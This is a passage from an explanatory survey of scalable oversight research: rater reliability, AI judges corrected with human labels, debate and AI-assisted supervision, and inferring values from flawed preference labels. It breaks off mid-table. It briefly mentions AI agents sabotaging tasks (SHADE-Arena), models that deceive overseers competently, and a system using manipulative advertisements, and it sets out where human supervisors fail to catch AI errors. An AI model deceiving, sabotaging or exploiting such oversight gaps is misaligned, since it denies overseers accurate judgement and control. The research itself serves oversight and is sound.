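These checks don't show whether raters understand a question the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both may be perfectly consistent. The developer has to ask raters how they understood the word. Repeating questions also costs money, though repeating a small subset may be enough to reveal a problem. Screening raters in advance looks less promising, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency.

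### Fitting people's answers to the learner

Researchers usually try to make a learning algorithm's assumptions fit how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose as the algorithm assumes they do. Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. In the paper's illustration, each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

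To learn from these comparisons, an algorithm has to assume what makes people prefer one path to another. The usual assumption is that they judge a path by its partial return, the points earned along it. Another is that they judge it by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. On one path, it ends up three moves further away and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. On the other, it ends up three moves closer and collects nothing, for a lower partial return of −3. But the best possible play from the start earns 50 − 6 = 44 points, and after the first path the vehicle is nine moves away, so it can earn at most −1 + 50 − 9 = 40. The first path therefore has a regret of 4, and the second has none. With β = 1, a person would choose the first path 88% of the time if they judged by partial return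 and 2% of the time if they judged by regret, so an algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret most of their choices.

The researchers taught all participants the point values so they could measure how closely the choices followed each rule. They then tried showing people the relevant quantity, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to choose by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to choose by regret.

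| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Did choices move towards the intended rule? | Did the algorithm learn better from them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules | Yes, for both |
| Trained people to calculate one of them | 10 | Yes, for both rules | Regret: yes. Partial return: no, worse |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Partial return: yes. Regret: no | Yes, for both |
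| Reworded the question | 9 | Partial return: slightly. Regret: no significant change | Yes, for both |
| Reworded the question in a game involving chance | 10 | No significant change towards either intended rule | Mixed for regret, better for the other rule |

The last column gives the researchers' reading of how often the learned reward function led to near-perfect play. Most of the groups were very small. In the game involving chance, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers replaced partial return with a rule that counts how much a path improved the vehicle's prospects, whether by skill or luck. They wrote a question to encourage people to apply that rule, but it made people's choices fit regret significantly better instead, so the effects of wording are hard to predict.

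Displaying the numbers works only if the developer already knows what people value, and then there is no need to ask them. Training is more realistic but demanding. People who had learned to calculate regret in one game did not follow it more closely in the next, perhaps partly because untrained people already tended to go by regret, which left less room to improve. They also reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return.

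These experiments did not test whether people can judge better. The participants already knew what each outcome was worth, and the changes affected only how they used that knowledge to choose. If a rater believes in the made-up notice period, teaching her to answer in the form the algorithm is designed for will only make her answers convey that mistake more accurately. Answers that closely fit that form also do not guarantee better learning. People trained to use partial return followed that rule closely, but the algorithm learned less from their choices than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering a full reward function from partial returns.

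Still, a supervisor's judgement is of little use if the algorithm misinterprets it. A more precise question can also separate things that a vague one mixes together. If somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins, a supervisor asked about the outcome would say that winning is better than losing, but a supervisor asked about the decision would say that buying the ticket was a mistake. The paper suggests collecting both kinds of answer. This would matter more for AI agents than for ordinary chatbots, because most chatbot training treats the chatbot's answer as a single step, and the rules for interpreting judgements then make little difference.

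Raters may also change their answers because they know what the answers are for. Treiman and colleagues, whose research the same paper cites, found that people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they wanted it to follow. Developers who want raters' own judgements, rather than what raters think a machine should learn, have to make that clear.

### When an expert can only rule an answer out

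Rewording a question cannot give people expertise they lack, but a specialist who does not know the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements.

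Suppose each question has K options, one of which is correct, and a different expert is responsible for each option. For every question, the developer picks one expert at random and asks whether her option is the answer. If she says yes, the developer has an ordinary label. If she says no, she has ruled out one wrong option. Because the developer chose the expert at random, each of the K − 1 wrong options was equally likely to be ruled out.

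Let A be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never chooses the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the expert ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). The share s of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option is therefore, on average:

s = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

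A = 1 − (K − 1) × s

If the model chose the ruled-out option on 10% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%, which can be calculated without anyone knowing the correct answers.

Each "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" answers, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with sixteen options and 20% accuracy.

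Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks. With 300 rule-outs, the estimated accuracy of a small OpenAI model on medical exam questions averaged 92.67% over three runs, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark with up to ten options per question, the estimate averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full key, but a single run had a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Estimates from ordinary labels alone had a standard error of 2.4 points, and combining those labels with rule-outs reduced it to 1.8. The researchers also used rule-outs to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

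However, they generated the rule-outs from answer keys, so the tests did not include real experts' mistakes and hesitations. The estimate also depends heavily on experts ruling out each wrong option equally often. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and otherwise always chooses the same plausible wrong option. If experts choose which option to rule out and always pick an absurd one, the model will never have chosen it, and its estimated accuracy will be 100%. If they always rule out the plausible one, the model will have chosen the ruled-out option 30% of the time (s = 30%), and the estimate will be 10%. Assigning experts at random prevents this, but the problem can return if they skip questions they find difficult.

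Expert errors also distort the result. If experts reject the correct option a fifth of the time when asked about it, and make no other mistakes, the estimate for the same model falls from 70% to about 59%. The method needs a fixed list of options, and many open problems can't be put in that form. Some can, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a program whether a fault lies in their part.

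### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

Human labels are expensive and difficult to collect, and Lambert reports that many new teams use AI feedback instead. An AI judge can score far more answers than people can, but it may consistently favour long or flattering ones. Teams can use a small set of careful human labels to measure that bias and correct for it.

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers about leases. Experts check a random 200 of them and approve 70%, while the judge approves 82% of the same 200. On this sample, the judge is too generous by 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 80 − 12 = 68%. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe a more general version, known as prediction-powered inference. For an evaluation like this one, it amounts to:

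corrected estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the human-checked answers)

With λ = 1, this gives 70 + (80 − 82) = 68%, as before. With λ = 0, it doesn't use the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely those verdicts follow the human ones. The correction removes the judge's bias on average only if the checked answers are a random sample of all the answers and the human labels are right. If the experts also overrate long answers, their bias will remain in the corrected estimate.

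More AI labels cannot make up for having very few human ones. With the best λ and unlimited AI labels, the variance of the estimate is still (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and the human ones. If ρ is 0.5, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a quarter.

The same limit applies when developers use corrected labels for training, but Frankel and colleagues get below it by accepting some of the judge's bias. Their method gives the human correction a weight of B² / (B² + V), where B is the size of the judge's bias and V is the lowest variance that an unbiased correction could achieve. If B² equals V, the weight is one half, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased correction. The method has to estimate B and V during training. In experiments on models of up to three billion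 parameters, it outperformed earlier corrections when human labels were scarce. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model is safe may be less willing to accept a known bias in exchange for a steadier estimate.

An AI judge can save only a limited amount of human work in evaluation if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that, in this case, no debiasing method can reduce the required number of ground truth labels by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

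For example, suppose the model and the judge each answer 90% of 1,000 two-option questions correctly, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. In the best case, they never make the same mistake. The judge then marks the model wrong on the 100 questions the model missed and on the 100 the judge itself missed, so half of its objections are false. Here ρ² is 0.44, which means the judge can save at most 44% of the human labels. If both are right 99% of the time, that limit rises to 49.5%. The judge saves less when they share some mistakes.

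The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller than the theorem allows. The theorem's condition probably holds when a developer evaluates a new model that may be better than any available judge. It may not hold when a strong model judges a weaker one, and if it doesn't, the saving can exceed half.

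## Does AI assistance make supervisors more accurate?

An AI model can also help a person judge instead of judging in her place. Suppose the rater comparing the two answers about a lease knows no tenancy law. An AI assistant could flag the notice period in answer B as nonexistent, and she could then check that one claim instead of assessing the whole answer. But she might accept the assistant's output without checking it, and her label would then only repeat that output. Researchers therefore have to compare assisted people with both unassisted people and the AI alone to find out whether the assistance works.

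### Four kinds of help

A critique describes what is wrong with an answer. The rater doesn't have to search for the fault herself, but she still has to check that it is real, because the critic can be wrong.

To give arguments for both sides, an AI writes the best case it can for each of two answers, A and B. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is right and overlook evidence against it. A rater who has read only a case for B may look for reasons to agree with it, and a case for A gives her a specific alternative to consider.

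Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, lets the two sides reply to each other before a human judge picks the winner. If the debater defending B relies on the made-up notice period, its opponent can challenge it to name the statute. The method works only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones, given what the judge can understand and check.

Splitting a task breaks one hard question into several easier ones. For the lease, the easier questions might be whether the contract lets the tenant leave early, how much notice the law requires, and whether she has already stayed for the minimum term. In versions researchers have tested recently, the AI splits the question, answers the parts it is confident about, passes the rest to a person and combines the answers. The method fails if the parts together do not settle the original question.

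### Early results and what followed

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an imperfect AI model. People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, both on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and on QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension. Also in 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed having models criticise their own outputs to help human evaluators. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. According to Shi and colleagues, CriticGPT improved individual people's performance, but people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

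Early results on debate were also encouraging. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single consultant who argued for one answer. However, the researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right only 50% of the time. This made the consultant a weak baseline. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

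In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) favour a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it chooses. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who always trusts it will be too, and any method of oversight has to do better than that. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with open consultancy, using weaker AI models as judges, and found no consistent advantage for debate overall. Debate made the judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong, but less accurate when it was right.

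Research on other kinds of decisions has found similar results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with AI systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

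Bowman and colleagues' participants did well and reported cross-examining the model, but this may not explain their success. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, longer conversations went with worse answers. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, the length of the conversation made no difference.

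Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the factual questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions with four options each. If she guesses the rest, she will get about 40 right. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers the 20 herself and copies the model on the other 80, she will get 20 + 48 = 68 right. That is better than her 40 alone and the model's 60, even though she caught no errors by questioning the model. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same strategy would give her 96, so her advantage over the model would shrink from 8 points to 1.

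The reanalysis makes the original result weak evidence that people can expose the errors of a model that knows more than they do. The correlation does not show that cross-examination was useless, though, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

### Can people beat an AI that is usually right?

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer themselves. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two options each. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. An OpenAI model from 2023 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model, and then answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested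 ways to test it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether its responses changed. A randomly chosen half also read AI-written arguments for both options.

| Who answered | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Participants, before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants, after talking to the model | 69% |
| Participants, after reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
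| The model alone | 75% |

People were much more accurate when they could talk to the model, but overall they were still significantly less accurate than the model alone (71% against 75%). The gap between 69% and 73% could be due to chance. Some participants knew that they might earn a £6 bonus if an AI could improve by copying their methods, but this had no significant effect on accuracy either.

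The two-sided arguments did seem to help on the questions the model had got wrong, where participants most needed help. Those who had read both arguments were more accurate on these questions than those who had not, with no matching loss on the questions the model had got right. Such a gain is hard to see in overall accuracy because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so an improvement of 12 percentage points on those would raise the average by just 3. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, though the result agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

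Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the answer from its responses. Those 40 cases are real oversight, but part of that oversight depends on the model being inconsistent. A model that was consistently mistaken, or that deceived people competently, would be harder to catch this way.

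#### More time and a search engine

In the second experiment, the researchers gave people better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final estimates. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

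The list of suggestions did not help. Participants got 73% of the questions right with it and 74% without it. In the first wave of the experiment, the list seemed to make people slightly worse (72% against 74%). In the second, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and let people decide when to stop, it made no clear difference. One likely reason is that many of the suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

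Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and the $15 bonus did not prevent this. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them somewhat to tell the two apart. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. People may have found support for some of an answer's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion. Similarly, a rater who confirms three true statements in answer B may then trust the fourth, the made-up notice period.

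Another possible explanation is that the questions were difficult and some of what people found online was misleading, whatever they believed beforehand. One way to separate the two explanations is to have people investigate the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. Ten people did this and got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show which explanation is right. Still, if web research alone gives about 73% and GPT-4 alone gives 75%, one might expect people with both to do better than 74%.

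Hiding the AI's answer from supervisors may not avoid the problem, because they may guess it. For example, someone investigating whether a model is aligned can predict that the model would say it is. If she already expects a capable model to be trustworthy, she may interpret the evidence to fit that answer.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters might always defer to the AI if they are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the same company that tested what an assistant should show people instead.

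The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was factually accurate. For each of 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of online raters working without help.

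However, the raters were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%) on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Combining separate human and AI judgements in this way is called hybridisation.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping raters with the sentences on which the AI was unsure. They used different raters for each and compared them with a group that had no help. For the main methods, the table shows how accuracy differed from that of the unaided group when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

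| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
| The verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and the verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
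| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Researchers call this harm over-reliance. Showing the search results, the quotations or the two opposing cases clearly avoided it, but only the quotations also made raters more accurate. Raters may simply have ignored the other two. The quotations may have worked because raters could use them to reach their own conclusions, and the quotations could be sound even where the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

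When the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, and again used them only where the AI was unsure, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This was higher than the accuracy of the AI alone and the 89.3% from combining the AI with unassisted raters. But the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, and earlier participants could return, so some of the extra two points may reflect practice rather than help from the quotations.

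By the third round, practice had raised the average unassisted rater's accuracy on all the sentences to 82.7%, from 75.1% in the first. The quotations no longer clearly helped on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and the full display, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

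### The loss that an average can hide

Fact-checking is only one part of supervising an AI. Shi and colleagues tested help on the wider range of tasks described earlier. Unassisted committees did nearly as well there as Sonnet (62.5% against 65.3%), but they were often right about different items. The researchers describe this using two quantities:

- The opportunity is the share of items on which the people are right and the AI is wrong. Here it was 12.7%.
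- The risk is the share on which the people are wrong and the AI is right. Here it was 15.5%.

A perfect chooser, which always picked the right answer when either source had it, would be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% of the items. Its gain over the better source always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. If people were right only where the AI was also right, the opportunity would be zero and consulting them could not improve accuracy.

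The study tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table compares committees with and without each kind of help. The last row with help is calculated from the study's other figures.

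| | Candidate answers from Sonnet: without → with | Task-splitting by Gemini: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change in human accuracy where that AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Human accuracy where that AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Accuracy of a perfect chooser between people and that AI | 78.0% → 72.4% | 76.6% → 71.4% |

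By the measure in the first row, task-splitting helped a little and candidate answers made almost no difference. But people given either kind of help agreed more with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The extra agreement when the AI was wrong removed corrections that only people could have supplied, and the extra agreement when it was right added nothing to a system that already had the AI's answer. With task-splitting, average human accuracy rose by 2 points, but the best possible result from combining people with Gemini fell by about 5.

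Some of the lost corrections may have been of little use. On a question with two options, a coin toss is right half the time when the AI is wrong, so a coin paired with an AI that is right 65% of the time would have an "opportunity" of more than 17%. Nobody could use it, because nothing indicates when the coin is right. Part of the 12.7% must be luck of this kind, but other parts follow a pattern. On one set of tasks about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly accused an AI assistant of deception in 31 cases that people judged correctly, and the reverse happened only twice. Among clearly described household tasks for a robot, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have allowed, while Sonnet refused two that people would have allowed.

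#### Why did people miss more of the AI's errors?

The candidate answers often included the right one, but raters rarely chose it when Sonnet's top choice was wrong. On the deception tasks, raters who picked a listed answer in such cases chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though they could not see which candidate was Sonnet's top choice. With task-splitting, raters often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

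A plausible reason can mislead raters. In one item, a user had asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects, and raters had to pick which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled something in a film the user had watched. All three unassisted raters correctly chose that reply. Sonnet wrote a note saying that the film seemed out of place, and all three raters who read it chose the other reply. The film may well have come up in an earlier part of the conversation that neither Sonnet nor the raters could see.

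These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate online study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They tested each kind of help with only one AI model. They also classified items by the answer that model gave when working alone, which was not always the advice raters saw. For some factual questions, the model working alone could search the web but the assistant could not. This may help explain why candidate answers lowered human accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points.

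An earlier study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on the items where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from items where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, human accuracy did not fall as it did in the later study, perhaps because people got only 28% of items right without help and so had few correct answers to lose.

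Xu and colleagues also found that the value of splitting a task depends on the task. Splitting raised human accuracy by 25 percentage points on reading comprehension and 10 on factual questions, but did not raise it on three sets of deception tasks. The model had split each of the conversations in those sets by topic, and the subtasks left out the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. These results are rough, since most of the sets contributed 30 items or fewer.

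Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model explain why each part mattered to the overall question. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks about AI agents that may be sabotaging their work, committees given these explanations scored 71.7%, compared with about 61% without them. Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so the improvement could come from people accepting its answers.

### When help works, and how to test it

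The evidence is strongest for help that gives people something they can check themselves, on items where the AI has good reason to be unsure. Both conditions held in the fact-checking experiment. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so the researchers could send people the sentences that they were likely to judge better than the AI. This is much harder elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and combining its answers with those of unassisted people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, people, models and confidence measures. Even the most successful rule for choosing between the person and the AI in each case scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

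Any rule that consults people only when the AI is unsure will miss the AI's confident mistakes. On unsafe household tasks, people could have corrected Sonnet in 39 cases where all five of its sampled answers gave the same wrong verdict, but the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Human supervisors may be most valuable for correcting errors like these.

Two other kinds of help deserve larger trials. Arguments for both sides may help people resist a wrong answer, though the fact-checking experiment found no benefit from a similar display. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice, which has reduced over-reliance in other research. This is unlikely to be enough by itself, because Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave a first estimate before they saw the AI's answer and still became more confident in its mistakes.

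A good trial would randomly assign people to work with or without AI help, and compare both groups with the AI alone. It would report accuracy separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong, and include enough items the AI got wrong to detect a change in accuracy on them. The AI's mistakes should arise naturally, since an AI told to argue for a false answer may do so unconvincingly. Researchers also need to track how long participants take and repeat the test as participants gain experience.

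Small differences in how researchers process the data can reverse the result. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven ratings per question from unassisted people but only three from assisted people. Larger committees vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful. On another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers but almost none of the assisted ones because of how people had typed them, which made one kind of assistance look better than it was. They corrected both problems before publishing.

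The hardest thing to test is whether AI assistance will keep making supervisors more accurate as AI systems improve. Nearly all these experiments used questions with a known answer and took minutes rather than days. Recchia and colleagues recommend using harder problems as models become more capable, and checking whether extra time helps people who start out believing the wrong answer. In their second experiment, an extra 20 minutes made these people more confident in the AI's mistakes.

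## How much can be inferred from flawed feedback?

Supervisors will get some labels wrong no matter how much help they have. To correct these errors, an AI has to infer what supervisors value from their choices. Extra labels reduce random error, but they do not show which choices were mistakes.

### One choice, two explanations

A rater who picks answer A may want A, or may want B and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat every explanation of behaviour as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the planner is the rule by which the person turns those values into actions, including all of their skill, biases and misunderstandings. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce.

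Any reward function can be proved compatible with any behaviour. For any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the person's values and produces exactly that behaviour, so that planner can be paired with any values. The proof assumes that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation could not help.

Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully reveal a person's values. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every value leaves the best action unchanged. A rational person's behaviour in one setting may also fit several sets of values, but watching her in enough other settings will rule out the wrong ones. If she may be irrational, watching her for longer may not help, because some planner (a way of turning values into actions) can make the wrong values fit whatever she does next.

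Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with four tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob probably has weaker cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These explanations give her opposite values, yet in both she acts rationally on her estimate of his hand.

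In practice, we could find out which is true by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because people already assume a great deal about one another. We might also find out by examining how she reached her decision, if we knew what each step in her thinking referred to.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the same evidence, a common rule is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest:

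- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and is perfectly rational.
- She values doing anything except what she does, and always chooses the worst action.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour.

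Suppose a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is changed so that all her values are reversed and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever values it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, though ordinary languages are not like this. It is also only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree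 about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for deciding. If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might rule out the absurd explanations, but it would not rule out the mirror image.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they can do this because they share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. An AI needs such assumptions too, and may contain some that nobody chose. For example, a system might show people manipulative advertisements and treat the resulting purchases as proof that they like the products. This relies on the assumption that people buy only what they value.

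### When some differences are harder to see

RLHF relies on such an assumption when it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which treats raters as equally reliable on every question. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, relaxes this assumption:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. They are 0 at 50%, 0.2 at 55% and 1 at 73%. Each answer's value is roughly what the rater would assign it after careful thought. The default, η, is a pull towards one answer regardless of these values, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer appears first. The rationality parameter, β, can now vary from question to question. It is high when the difference between the answers is obvious, for example because one is incoherent, and low when the difference takes effort to notice.

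Xing bases the formula on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. The formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions, and Xing otherwise uses it as a reasonable approximation.

Raters may split almost evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good (a close comparison) or because one is much better but raters rarely notice why (a hidden comparison). A standard reward model learns the same small difference in both cases. Mistaking a hidden comparison for a close one matters most for safety, because raters are likely to miss a harmful flaw in a fluent answer.

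Hidden comparisons also need far more labels. Even if the developer knows β and there is no default, identifying the better of two answers that differ by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 4 labels if β = 1 and at least 325 if β = 0.1.

#### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Raters might be given three new answers to the tenant's question. The best, A, points out a clause in her contract that lets her leave early. B overlooks the clause but gives the correct notice period. C gives a made-up notice period. When raters compare B with C, the conflicting notice periods prompt many of them to check and discover C's error. Nothing prompts them to check when they compare A with C, and few know enough law to see why A is better than B.

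The table applies Xing's model to such a case, with values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and no defaults. The last column gives the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels for each pair.

| Comparison | Value difference | β | Raters who choose the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| B with C | 1 | 1 | 73% | 65% |
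| A with C | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 63% |

The majority is right in every comparison, but the fitted model ranks B above A because fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. A's win rates total 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B's total 0.45 + 0.73 = 1.18, and C's total 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72. B comes first because C's fault is much easier to notice next to B than next to A.

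*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training in general ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that, for pairwise choices, amounts to adding up these win rates. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this ranking is exact when comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can assign any scores. Collecting more labels would therefore only make the wrong order more certain.

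The ranking also depends on which questions the developer asks. If raters compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted model would put A first, even though nobody's judgement had changed. The developer could also recover the right order by following the majorities instead of fitting scores. But that works here only because there are no defaults, since a strong enough default can make a majority wrong.

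#### The cycle condition

A Bradley–Terry model calculates the log odds for each pair by subtracting one score from another. The scores cancel around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, so the log odds must add up to zero. In the example they add up to 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.0, so no set of scores can fit the labels exactly. A would have to beat C 77% of the time to match the other two results. Xing proves that an exact fit exists if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop.

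Labels that meet this condition can still be misleading. If β is the same for every question and there are no defaults, the scores match the true values apart from their scale. But if raters give each answer a fixed bonus for its length, the bonuses also cancel around every loop. The labels in the earlier example, where raters unwittingly gave a long answer 2 extra points, would meet the condition, and the reward model would learn the bonus as part of the answer's value.

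#### What the labels cannot separate

Even a single result has many possible explanations. If 55% of raters choose A over B, the log odds are 0.2, and each row below fits that result equally well.

| Value of A minus value of B | β | Default in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
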